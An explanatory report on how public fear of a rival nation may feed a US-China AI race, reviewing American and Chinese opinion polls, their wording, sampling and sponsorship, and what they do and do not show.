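# Public Threat Perceptions Between Rival Nations and the AI Race

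## How could public fear of a rival affect a race in AI?

In international relations, threat perception is a person's belief that another country is able and willing to harm their own. Armies, missiles and trade have long contributed to that belief, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does too. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 87% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. In China, most survey respondents see the United States as a threat to their country's security.

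The two countries are also the main competitors in building AI. An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get ahead. The hurry gives companies reason to cut back on testing and governments reason to let them. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make another less secure, so that it responds in kind. Public opinion is one of the causes of the race if frightened citizens push their governments towards such steps; otherwise, the causes lie with companies, armed forces and leaders. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, still listed the effect of race talk on support for international cooperation as an open question.

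### Three beliefs that polls often mix

The public belief that matters most for an AI race is that a rival will use AI against us. It combines two separate beliefs, that AI itself is dangerous and that a particular country is hostile. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* covers the first with a question about whether the technology does more harm than good. For the second, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,592 American citizens in late August whether China, Russia, Canada and other countries were friends or enemies of the United States.

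People can hold any of these without the others. Someone may fear what AI will do to jobs and schools but have no view on China, or regard China as an enemy because of Taiwan but think AI is mostly hype. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, so a Chinese respondent can be optimistic about the technology and still fear what the US government might do with it.

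The beliefs can also lead people to support different policies. Someone who thinks AI itself is dangerous has a reason to want everyone to slow down, including their own country. Those who expect an AI attack might want faster development at home, better-protected hospitals and power grids, or a treaty, so their fear alone does not determine which policy they support.

Even a question about the third belief can be read in several ways. Gallup asked about "foreign governments", so respondents could have been thinking of Russia or North Korea rather than China. An "attack" could mean forged videos before an election, a hacked water plant or a swarm of drones. The Chinese finding concerns security in general. The two results therefore don't prove that Americans and Chinese fear each other's AI equally, because they come from different questions.

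*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that attitudes to AI depend heavily on how it is used. People tend to accept AI that helps a human do a job, such as reading medical scans, and to distrust it where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. A general question about whether AI is dangerous therefore leaves each respondent to choose which uses to think about.

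### From fear to a race, link by link

The argument that public fear feeds an AI race starts with people who fear a rival's AI and therefore favour building faster at home. Their government and companies act on that wish, or use it to justify what they already planned to do. The rival's public and leaders see these actions as a threat, become more afraid, and favour building faster too, which gives the first country more to fear than it had at the start.

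Each link can fail. Fear may not make people want faster AI development, since it can just as easily make them want rules or talks. Those who do want speed may not act on it. For example, a voter who fears Chinese AI may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Dreksler and colleagues caution that people's attitudes to AI are a poor guide to what they will do about it, politically or otherwise.

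Governments can also shape public fear of a rival. In America's AI Action Plan, President Trump's administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess "adversary AI systems", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. This shows that the government treats foreign AI as a rival's asset, but not that voters asked it to. Officials may have reached the view by themselves, and the public may have learned its fear from them. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a politician, company or expert from which people take their opinion. Where public opinion comes mostly from such cues, the fear measured in polls is largely a result of the race and does little to cause it.

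Then the rival has to notice and feel threatened. Chinese leaders presumably care less about American polls than about American budgets and export controls. After Washington restricted sales of high-end chips, Chinese firms concentrated on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW. They were responding to American policy, but a firm short of chips has commercial reasons to economise, so it is hard to tell how much fear of American AI contributed. The last step depends on Chinese politics. Chinese citizens cannot vote out leaders who build AI too slowly, so their fear might have very little effect, though it could matter if leaders want to look strong.

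A loop of this kind does not have to make fear grow indefinitely, even if every link holds. Fear in one country leads to a wish for speed, then an action, then fear in the rival country, and the same three steps lead back to the first country. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps passes on half of the fear it receives. Then 0.5⁶, or about one sixty-fourth, of the original fear returns, and the loop has little effect. If each step passes on nine tenths, about 53% returns, and repeated rounds bring the total to roughly double the original fear, where it levels off. Fear grows without limit only if some steps amplify it, as when leaders mistake a defensive measure for preparation to attack. Nobody can measure fear this precisely, but the arithmetic shows that the loop's effect depends on how strong each link is, not only on whether it exists.

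### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The strongest public models are American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and also some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open-weight model in cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. China also has the advantage of more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single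 lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. A lead of months is short enough for people in both countries to believe that China could overtake the United States.

### How to read the polls

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains that pollsters recruit probability panels by random draw, usually from lists of home addresses or telephone numbers, so they know each person's chance of being selected. Opt-in samples consist of people who volunteered online. Pollsters then fill quotas, such as for women or graduates, or weight the answers afterwards to make the sample resemble the country. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. If volunteers are more anxious about technology than other people of the same age and schooling, quotas for age and schooling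 will not reveal the difference.

In 2021 Pew, an American research organisation, gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults drawn from three probability panels and three opt-in providers. It reported the result in a chapter titled *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Enns and Marshall (2026) counter in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, and Pew runs one of the panels it tested. The question is pressing for surveys about AI because good samples are scarce. Among 112 studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or weights, and 43% recruited online with no adjustment.

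The margin of error measures how far a poll's result could be off because of who happened to be sampled. At the usual 95% confidence level it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup's survey on AI and national security reached 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, which gives a margin of a little under 2 points. For a subgroup of 250, say young Republicans, it is about 6. Chance alone could easily explain a 3-point difference between two polls of 1,000 people. The formula assumes a random sample and honest answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by Pew in which 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents gave bogus answers that leaned towards approval, enough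 to overwhelm any finding about a small minority.

The wording of a poll question usually skews the results more than chance does. People tend to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the question, and *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found this habit large enough to distort estimates of what the public believes. A poll that asks people to agree or disagree that China's AI threatens America will therefore tend to find more fear than one that asks them to choose between two opposing statements. YouGov, a polling firm, warns of the same bias and also of questions that give a reason for only one side.

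A trade-off question, which makes people choose between two goods, can reverse a majority. In a hypothetical poll, pollsters ask a random half of respondents, "Should the government require companies to test powerful AI models before release?" They ask the other half the same question with the words "even if this let China take the lead in AI?" added. Suppose that 35% of the public want testing even if China takes the lead, 30% want it but care more about the lead, 25% oppose it and 10% do not know. The first wording yields 65% for testing and 25% against, while the second yields 35% for and 55% against. One newspaper can report that Americans back safety tests by a wide margin and another that most Americans put staying ahead of China first, even though nobody has changed their mind. Some respondents may also doubt the longer question's premise that testing would let China take the lead,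 but they have no way to reject it.

People were assigned to read one version or the other at random, so the difference between the groups comes from the added words. Researchers call this design a survey experiment. Reversals of this size happen in real polls. In January 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans about military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% were in favour and 25% against. When the question included the words "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support fell to 43% and opposition rose to 48%. Pew gives these figures as a warning to survey writers in its guide *Questionnaire design* (2020).

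Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers to later ones. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a question about crime rates that changes how safe people then say they feel. Five questions about Chinese hacking would presumably affect answers to a sixth about AI in the same way. This is why Pew Research Center keeps wording and context constant when it measures change over time, and publishes the full questionnaire with each report. Many respondents have also never thought about the subject, and pollsters seldom let them say so. Only 11% of the AI questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used offered "I don't know" as an answer.

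It also helps to know who paid for a poll, because a sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to publicise. Gallup produced its national security survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. MacKenzie's *Poll* presents a Morning Consult poll of over 2,000 voters on foreign AI threats, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. The research linking funders to findings comes mostly from medicine, so it is uncertain how much sponsorship skews AI polls.

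Survey answers from China warrant more caution. In every country, some people tell pollsters what sounds acceptable instead of what they think, which researchers call social desirability bias. Under an authoritarian government, respondents can also be afraid, because they cannot be sure who will read their answers. This probably skews answers toward the official line, since calling the United States a threat is safe, while calling Beijing's own AI policy reckless might be risky. An answer that matches the government's position is therefore weak evidence of private belief, and one that contradicts it is fairly strong evidence. Guarded respondents may still sincerely hold the official view, whether they reached it themselves or state media persuaded them. There is also little research to check the answers against. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues collected, 28.3% covered the United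 States and 8.4% covered China.

Researchers can get around some of this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their view of the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement. The method needs large samples, and it cannot help with questions that the authorities would not let a pollster ask.

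## What do Americans fear from foreign AI?

The most direct measure is a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which members of Gallup's standing panel answered online. In it, 87% of respondents said foreign governments were likely to attack the United States with AI (43% "very likely" and 44% "somewhat likely"). Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported the result in October, five months after the survey ended.

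It was easy to answer "yes" because the question was loosely worded and allowed 20 years for an attack to happen. Someone who has read about Russian hackers writing phishing emails with a chatbot could answer "very likely" without being worried. The 87% figure measures what people expect to happen and doesn't show how much damage they think an attack would do.

Vigers and Lall note that people across demographic groups share this expectation. Respondents were much more divided when Gallup asked whether advances in AI would make national security risks better or worse. Gallup found that 37% said better, 41% said worse, 15% expected a neutral effect and 8% did not know. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more likely to say worse, while those aged 65 and over, men, Republicans and AI users were more hopeful. The gap between the oldest group and adults under 30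 was especially wide. Axios reports that 44% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were hopeful, as were 42% of men and 32% of women.

If 87% of adults expect an attack and 37% think AI will reduce national security risks, at least 24% must believe both. They may see AI as a defence as well as a weapon. In Gallup's survey, 41% said AI would help the military detect threats, and 38% said it would improve intelligence. For each of the five military tasks Gallup listed, between 20% and 32% had no opinion, so these views are probably not very settled.

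Other pollsters have got quite different results on AI and national security by asking different questions. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in July 2025 whether AI poses a serious threat to national security. The 41% who said yes match Gallup's 41%, but only 23% said no and 36% were not sure. In a Morning Consult poll for TechNet, a technology industry group, most adults agreed that AI has the potential to help strengthen national security (Axios, 2024). People can agree with that and still think the risks are greater than the benefits, so TechNet's majority is compatible with Gallup's 37%.

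It is unknown whether more Americans expect an attack now than in 2025. Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust, training and the economy, and gives no new figure for foreign attacks. It shows that 68% of adults call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, when the 87% figure was recorded.

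### A second poll, eleven points lower

In February 2025, Morning Consult put a similar question to 2,076 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which gives the full wording, voters first read that foreign adversaries could use AI to harm the country through cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, espionage and surveillance. They then rated how likely "foreign actors" were to do so. In total, 76% thought it likely, with 43% choosing "very likely" (the same share as in Gallup's survey) and 33% "somewhat likely". Another 11% thought it unlikely, and 12% had no opinion.

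Excluding people who had no opinion raises the 76% to 87%, the same as in the other poll. Much of the apparent gap between the polls may therefore come from voters who did not know, although the exact match is partly coincidence. ARI asked about "harm", which is a lower bar than "attack", and about "foreign actors", which could include criminal gangs. Both wordings should raise ARI's figure. Gallup asked about an attack within 20 years, which should raise Gallup's.

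ARI's questionnaire also steered voters towards worry. The first question opened with the claim that China's latest models were on par with American ones, although they were months behind according to Epoch AI's figures. Voters then had to choose between two alarmed statements and a calm one. Of those surveyed, 47% said China's advances threaten national security, 30% said China could overtake the US economy, and 23% were not concerned. Yet by Morning Consult's counts, only about 43% of the sample were aware of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had topped the app charts a few weeks before. So at least a third of voters chose an alarmed statement without knowing of DeepSeek. Many of them may have learned about China's progress from the question itself.

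MacKenzie also announced that national security topped ARI's list of AI issues that voters wanted the Trump administration to address, with 63% selecting it, ahead of misinformation at 57% and job losses at 46%. But voters saw that list only after seven questions about China, foreign attacks, national security and technological competition, and a different issue might well have come first if the list had been at the start of the poll.

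Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) returned to the subject in May 2026 with a smaller poll of 750 Republican voters. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 43% were very concerned and 40% somewhat concerned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm. Because the question combined criminals with foreign governments, the result doesn't show how many voters feared a rival nation such as China. It also can't be combined with the 2025 result to show a trend, because the poll surveyed only Republicans and asked how concerned they were, not how likely they thought the harm was.

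Both sponsors benefit from a high number. SCSP wants the United States to compete harder in technology, while ARI wants safeguards, and in ARI's release its head of government affairs urged Congress to do more about biological, chemical and other AI risks. It is somewhat reassuring that two groups with different aims got nearly the same answer from two polling firms. But neither had much reason to ask next how bad an attack would be, or how often people think about one.

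### What kind of attack, and by whom?

Other polls suggest which foreign governments Americans have in mind. In a 2025 survey covered by The Washington Times (2025), nearly half of Americans picked China as the greatest threat and just over a quarter picked Russia. Iran and North Korea each got less than 5%. The Pearson Institute and AP-NORC found a similar pattern in September 2021, before the chatbot boom, when more Americans saw the Chinese and Russian governments as a threat to the country's cybersecurity than saw Iran, other governments or private groups as one. Some of the 87% are probably expressing this older fear of hacking and see AI as the newest tool for it.

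No published American poll appears to have asked people who expect a foreign AI attack whether they picture a cyberattack, propaganda or weapons. The closest available questions are about particular harms. Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025) includes a question about stolen data, and Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* includes one about cyberattacks. Smeltz and El Baz's *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* reports a June 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, in which 1,022 adults rated five threats from technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

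| Poll | Who does the harm | Harm | Strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute, February 2025 | Foreign countries | Theft of personal information | 65% very concerned |
| Smeltz and El Baz, June 2025 | Nobody named | AI-generated misinformation | 62% critical threat |
| Smeltz and El Baz, June 2025 | Malign actors, such as unfriendly nations and terrorists | Decryption of critical data infrastructure | 51% critical threat |
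| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Nobody named | Cyberattacks with AI | 58% extremely or very concerned |

Of these, only the Cicero Institute's question is clearly about a foreign state, and the harm it describes is personal. Republicans (71%) were somewhat more likely than Democrats (65%) and independents (60%) to be very concerned. But in the same poll, 67% of voters were very concerned about criminals who use AI for impersonation and child pornography, so foreign governments were not clearly the greater worry. The Cicero Institute itself argues in *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* that the United States must lead in AI, and warns that too much regulation would drive research abroad. Worry about foreign AI is thus useful both to a group that wants more rules and to one that wants fewer.

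The Chicago Council's results suggest that people worry most about harms they might meet in daily life. Misinformation and the loss of privacy (58%) ranked above broken encryption, which ranked above job losses (45%). A false video can come as easily from a domestic political campaign or a teenager as from Moscow, and Smeltz and El Baz did not ask which source people had in mind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. That question did not separate foreigners from fellow citizens either.

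The largest gap in the polling is on weapons. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons, but not how afraid people were of another country's.

### Who is ahead?

Fear of a rival's AI should depend partly on how advanced people think it is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12% thought the reverse. Another 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. Those who named a leader chose China by three to one, even though the strongest public models are American.

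Women (41%) were more likely than men (31%) to put China ahead, and Democrats (43%) more likely than Republicans (30%). Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China (36%), but users were more likely to name the United States (16% against 9%) and less likely to be unsure. On the day Pew published the survey, President Trump said "We're leading China" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). Pew had finished its interviews almost a month earlier, so the survey can't show whether he persuaded anyone. In those interviews, 17% of Republicans put the United States ahead.

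Pew's result does not establish that confidence has fallen sharply since Gallup's 2025 survey, because the two surveys asked different questions. Gallup asked whether the United States was gaining or losing ground in AI against all other countries, while Pew asked about its position relative to China alone. A country can be ahead and still be losing ground. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 22% of Gallup's respondents thought the United States was falling behind other countries, 12% thought it was moving ahead, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure.

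A third result contradicts Pew's more directly. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and majorities in 11 of them put China ahead on AI capability and innovation, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The United States was one of the exceptions, with 51% of Americans putting their own country ahead, Futurism reported. Half of Pew's respondents chose "equal" or "not sure", which explains some of the difference but not all of it, because only a quarter of those who chose either country chose the United States. The rest may be due to Public First's wording, which covered innovation as well as capability, or to its sample. Until someone asks the same sample both questions, it is safer to say that many Americans believe China leads than that most do.

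Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026), in *What Americans Think About American Power Today*, found that a larger share, 63%, said China had a technological advantage. They designed the survey at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and YouGov conducted it with 1,500 adults in late November 2025. It asked about technology in general, which may have made respondents think of electric cars, phones and high-speed trains. Majorities of both Democrats (74%) and Republicans (52%) said China was ahead in technology. Far fewer respondents said China was ahead on any other dimension of power, including the economy (42%).

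### How much does leading matter?

Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. It was "extremely" or "very" important to 43%, "somewhat" important to 34%, and "not too" or "not at all" important to 22%. RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel a similar question in spring 2025 and reported what sounds like stronger support. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) described the public's answer as "a resounding yes".

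Most of the contrast comes from the different cutoffs the organisations used. RAND's 72% includes everyone who answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The comparable group in Pew's survey is probably the 77% who called leadership at least somewhat important. Pew's 43% reflects a stricter cutoff, and it falls between the 37% who answered 10 in RAND's survey and the roughly 57% who answered 8 or higher. Gallup's result also fits the pattern, with 79% saying it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Roughly three quarters of Americans would like their country to lead, and about four in ten feel strongly about it.

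Some of the remaining difference could be real change. RAND surveyed people within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough, when Chinese AI was new to the news, and Pew surveyed them more than a year later. Pew also asked only about developing AI, while RAND asked about developing and using it. Because the surveys used different questions and scales, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to time.

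Both surveys found that men and older people care more about leading in AI. In Pew's, 56% of adults 65 and over call it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The share is also higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%). Views of China differ by age too. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China* reports that 62% of Baby Boomers but only 34% of Generation Z call China's rise a critical threat. In Gallup's survey, however, young people were more likely to think AI would make national security worse. Older Americans tend to worry about the rival country and younger ones about the technology, and averages for the whole public don't show this difference.

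Democrats and women name China as the leader more often than Republicans and men do, yet they attach less importance to American leadership. We would expect the opposite if falling behind simply created pressure to race. The causation might run the other way, since people who badly want their country to be first may be reluctant to believe that it isn't.

After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were hardly more worried about China leading. It inferred that the wish to lead comes from the promise of the technology, and the worry about China from broader views of China. The inference about China is plausible, and it fits ARI's finding that some voters were alarmed without knowing of DeepSeek. The inference about the wish to lead is weaker, because people who rate themselves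 as familiar with AI may work in technology or follow the news closely, and either could make them keener on American leadership. RAND paid for the study from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so no client stood to gain from the result.

RAND also pointed out that Americans have a strong appetite for Chinese technology. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and a third of American adults use TikTok despite years of national security warnings. The people who use these apps are not necessarily the ones who want America to lead. About 28% of RAND's respondents rated American leadership at 5 or lower, and most TikTok users could come from that group. Still, plenty of people surely want America to win and also use TikTok, and one download has no visible effect on national security. Their behavior suggests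 that, for many, concern about Chinese AI is an opinion about what the government should do and has little bearing on their own habits.

The Carnegie survey has the best evidence on how much people think they would lose. If China overtook the United States in power and influence, 62% of respondents expected their own lives to stay the same (54%) or improve, and only 14% expected them to become much worse. Among those 65 and over, 52% expected some deterioration, against 27% of adults under 30. Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the public would probably not accept large costs to stay ahead of China, a conclusion that suits their project's aim of finding ways to reduce conflict. The question was also about power in general, rather than AI, and about respondents' own lives. Someone could expect no change in their own life and still think that a Chinese lead in military AI would be a disaster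 for Taiwan.

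## What do people in China fear from American AI?

No known survey in English or Chinese asks people in China whether they expect the United States to use AI against them. There is therefore no Chinese figure to compare with the 87% of Americans who, according to Vigers and Lall, expect AI attacks by foreign governments.

Censorship probably explains only part of the gap. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that the authorities often restrict or ban polling in China, and China Pulse, a large survey of Chinese views on foreign affairs, excludes questions about domestic policy. But a question about American AI would concern foreign policy, and pollsters in China already ask directly whether the United States is a threat.

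The survey closest to this question is about military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. It measured support for six military uses of AI, from advising commanders to weapons that kill without human approval. Those weapons had the least support in every country. Across all nine countries combined, people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armed forces use it. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that some respondents see military AI as both dangerous and necessary. A Chinese respondent might well think so because of American AI, but support for military AI doesn't show whose AI people fear.

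The remaining questions are about the United States in general, lists of dangers that include AI, or AI without mention of a specific country.

### How threatening is the United States?

Most people in China regard the United States as a threat, and the share who do may be growing. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports two rounds of China Pulse, a survey that the Carter Center, an American nonprofit, runs with Emory University. In July and August 2025, 61% of 1,428 respondents agreed that the United States threatens China's national security and 20% disagreed. Between late October and New Year's Day, 73% of 2,506 agreed and 14% disagreed.

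Chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points between samples of this size, so the 12-point rise needs another explanation. The Chinese wording was nearly the same in both rounds, except that the earlier version had a particle suggesting the threat had already taken shape. However, the summer round was a pilot run to refine the questions, and it may have reached a somewhat different mix of people. The agree-or-disagree format casts some doubt on the 73% but not on the rise, since both rounds used it.

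Among respondents who saw a threat, 83% named Taiwan, 80% named American economic influence, fewer than half named American culture, and 31% named political values such as democracy. The first two shares equal about 61% and 58% of the whole sample. *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Broomby, 2025) reports similar figures from a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, in which 57% of Chinese respondents considered a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan a major threat and 55% said the same of American economic competition.

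The leading threats in both polls could include AI, though they don't mention it. Zeller and colleagues link the economic worry to the struggle over advanced chips, which companies need to train AI models. A respondent who resents American chip controls would probably have chosen "economic influence", and one who worries about American drones over the Taiwan Strait would have chosen Taiwan.

The same people also see common interests with the United States, often in the areas where they feel most threatened. In China Pulse, 75% said the two countries had common interests in trade, 71% in global security and 68% in technological innovation, but only 29% in education. At least 41% of respondents must therefore see the United States as a threat and also see a common interest in innovation. This doesn't amount to support for joint work on AI, since "technological innovation" also covers batteries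 and cancer drugs, and rivals can have a common interest in a technology because both want to sell it.

Seeing the United States as strong does not seem to make people more hostile, either. Broomby reports that respondents who thought the American economy was stronger were more likely to favour friendly cooperation, while those who thought China's was stronger were more likely to want to limit American power. If the same held for AI, a Chinese public that believed its country was ahead might be less open to negotiation. Nobody has tested that, and people who already dislike the United States may be more inclined to think China is ahead.

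### Do Chinese fear Americans more than Americans fear them?

In a Rockefeller Foundation poll of 35,399 people in 34 countries in July and August 2026, 51% of Chinese respondents called the United States a main threat, and 45% of Americans said the same of China. The figures come from Sputnik's *民调：45%的美国人认为中国是主要威胁* (2026), a Russian state media report, so they deserve some caution. With roughly 1,000 people per country, a 6-point gap is only a little larger than chance could produce, so the two publics look about equally wary of each other. China Pulse earlier found 73% among Chinese respondents, but it takes less to agree that a country poses a threat than to call it a main one, so the lower figure does not mean that Chinese fear has fallen.

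In the other comparison, the Chinese public looks much calmer. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) scores 32 risks from 0 to 100, using November 2025 polls of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries. Chinese respondents ranked the United States as the greatest risk to their country, followed by trade wars and a future pandemic. But the United States scored only 38, and Americans gave a higher score to every risk on their own list except the European Union.

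Part of the difference comes from how the index works. Pollsters ask five questions about each risk: how great it is, how soon it will arrive, whether it is growing, how much damage it would do and how well prepared the country is. The answers count equally, so confidence in one's own government lowers the score. Only 8% of Chinese respondents considered their country unprepared for the threat from the United States. Someone who thinks America is dangerous but China can handle it would get a middling score.

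The list also includes "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Its score in China was at most 28, because three other risks scored at least as high and the lowest of those scored 28. The item names no country, so it measures worry about the technology. The Munich Security Conference itself advises caution with the Chinese results because respondents may have been guarded.

### Where AI ranks among Chinese security fears

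The most detailed evidence comes from *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank in Beijing. CISS surveyed adults in mainland China online in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence, and kept 2,000 valid responses. Respondents rated how seriously 17 dangers threaten China, and the table shows nine of these.

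| Danger | High or very high threat | Low or very low threat |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 60% | 13% |
| International financial or economic crisis | 46% | 22% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 44% | 24% |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 43% | 26% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 42% | 26% |
| AI used in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% | 29% |
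| Conventional war breaking out or escalating | 34% | 30% |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI becoming a reality | 30% | 38% |
| Nuclear war | 25% | 45% |

Respondents rated the danger of a technological blockade and decoupling well above either of the AI items. A technological blockade means cutting China off from advanced foreign technology, such as the best chips, and decoupling means separating the two economies' supply chains. Respondents rated AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields about as threatening as conventional war. For AI that escapes human control, more people chose a low rating than a high one.

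Neither AI item mentions the United States. The Chinese original, CISS's *中国人的国际安全观* (2025), refers only to the application of AI technology in these fields, without specifying who applies it or against whom. Respondents may have thought of the Pentagon, terrorists or an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The blockade item does contain the phrase "against China", and few respondents can have doubted that the United States was leading the blockade.

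CISS also asked people which statements about American strategy they agreed with, allowing more than one answer. About 79% agreed that the United States is trying to contain China's development and rise, 13% that it wants healthy competition, and 15% that it wants to cooperate for the prosperity of both countries. Chinese officials often accuse the United States of containment, so agreeing with that statement was also the safe answer. CISS has some interest in the result as well, because it says part of its mission is to explain China's policy positions to the world.

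Although respondents feared containment, more than two thirds rated China's military security positively, and as many did so for its technological security, which the survey explained as the capacity to innovate and the supply of talent. When CISS asked about the most important influence on relations with the United States, 52% chose economic and trade interests and under 8% chose technological competition. Respondents did think the United States had a large effect on China's technological development, rating it 3.4 out of 5, about the same as its effect on the economy. They rated its effect on their personal lives at 2.3. An ordinary Chinese citizen may regard American chip controls as a serious matter for the country without personally worrying about them.

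### An experiment with the news

CISS also tested whether the tone of news reports changes what people think of the United States. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a report on US-China trade with a positive, negative or neutral tone. All four groups then rated the United States out of 100. The group that read nothing gave it 40.7. Readers of negative news gave it 35.3, readers of positive news 48.1 and readers of neutral news 49.8.

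A single news report seems able to shift opinion of a rival by up to 15 points. The neutral report raised the rating slightly more than the positive one, but if the groups had about 500 people each, chance could easily explain a gap of under two points. It is more surprising that neutral news raised the rating at all. Perhaps people who read no report answered with hostile coverage already in mind, and reading a neutral report made others forget that coverage for a few minutes.

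Another result makes that explanation less certain. In the group that read nothing, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, compared with 33% of all respondents. This was the highest share of the four groups, higher even than among people who had just read bad news about trade. A hostile report seems unlikely to make people like the country less but be more willing to live there. The groups may have differed before they read anything, since CISS does not report assigning people to them at random.

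CISS also writes that 95% of respondents expressed "complete support" for trade countermeasures against the United States, but it gives shares of 56% for the group that read nothing and 49% for the group that read positive news. These figures can't all be right. The table of threats adds up and seems more dependable.

If the experiment's main result holds, a few months of friendlier or angrier coverage could change the results of the other Chinese surveys without any change in American behaviour. Four in five of CISS's respondents said they learn about other countries from the news media, and 70% from social media. Feelings may also change more easily than beliefs about power. The group that read nothing gave the highest rating of the American effect on China's technological development, but its 3.39 was barely above the overall average of 3.36. All the reports in the experiment were about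 trade, and a story about American AI weapons might have had a much larger effect or no effect.

### How much does AI itself worry people?

Most surveys suggest that Chinese people are not very afraid of AI in general, so they may not be very afraid of American AI either. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* compares members of Generation Z in 33 markets, using an online survey from July and August 2025. Only 13% of young Chinese rated "the dangers of artificial intelligence" a "very serious" global problem, the highest of four ratings, compared with 40% of young Americans, who tied with young Indians for the highest share.

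The wording was the same everywhere, so this is a fair comparison of strong worry about AI. However, it leaves out people who answered "somewhat serious", and there could be many of them in China. Young people in Japan and Thailand (12% each) were as unlikely as young Chinese to choose the strongest answer, so an authoritarian government can't be the whole explanation. GlobeScan suggests that low concern may help countries such as China develop AI faster, but this is speculation because the survey didn't measure policy or the speed of AI development.

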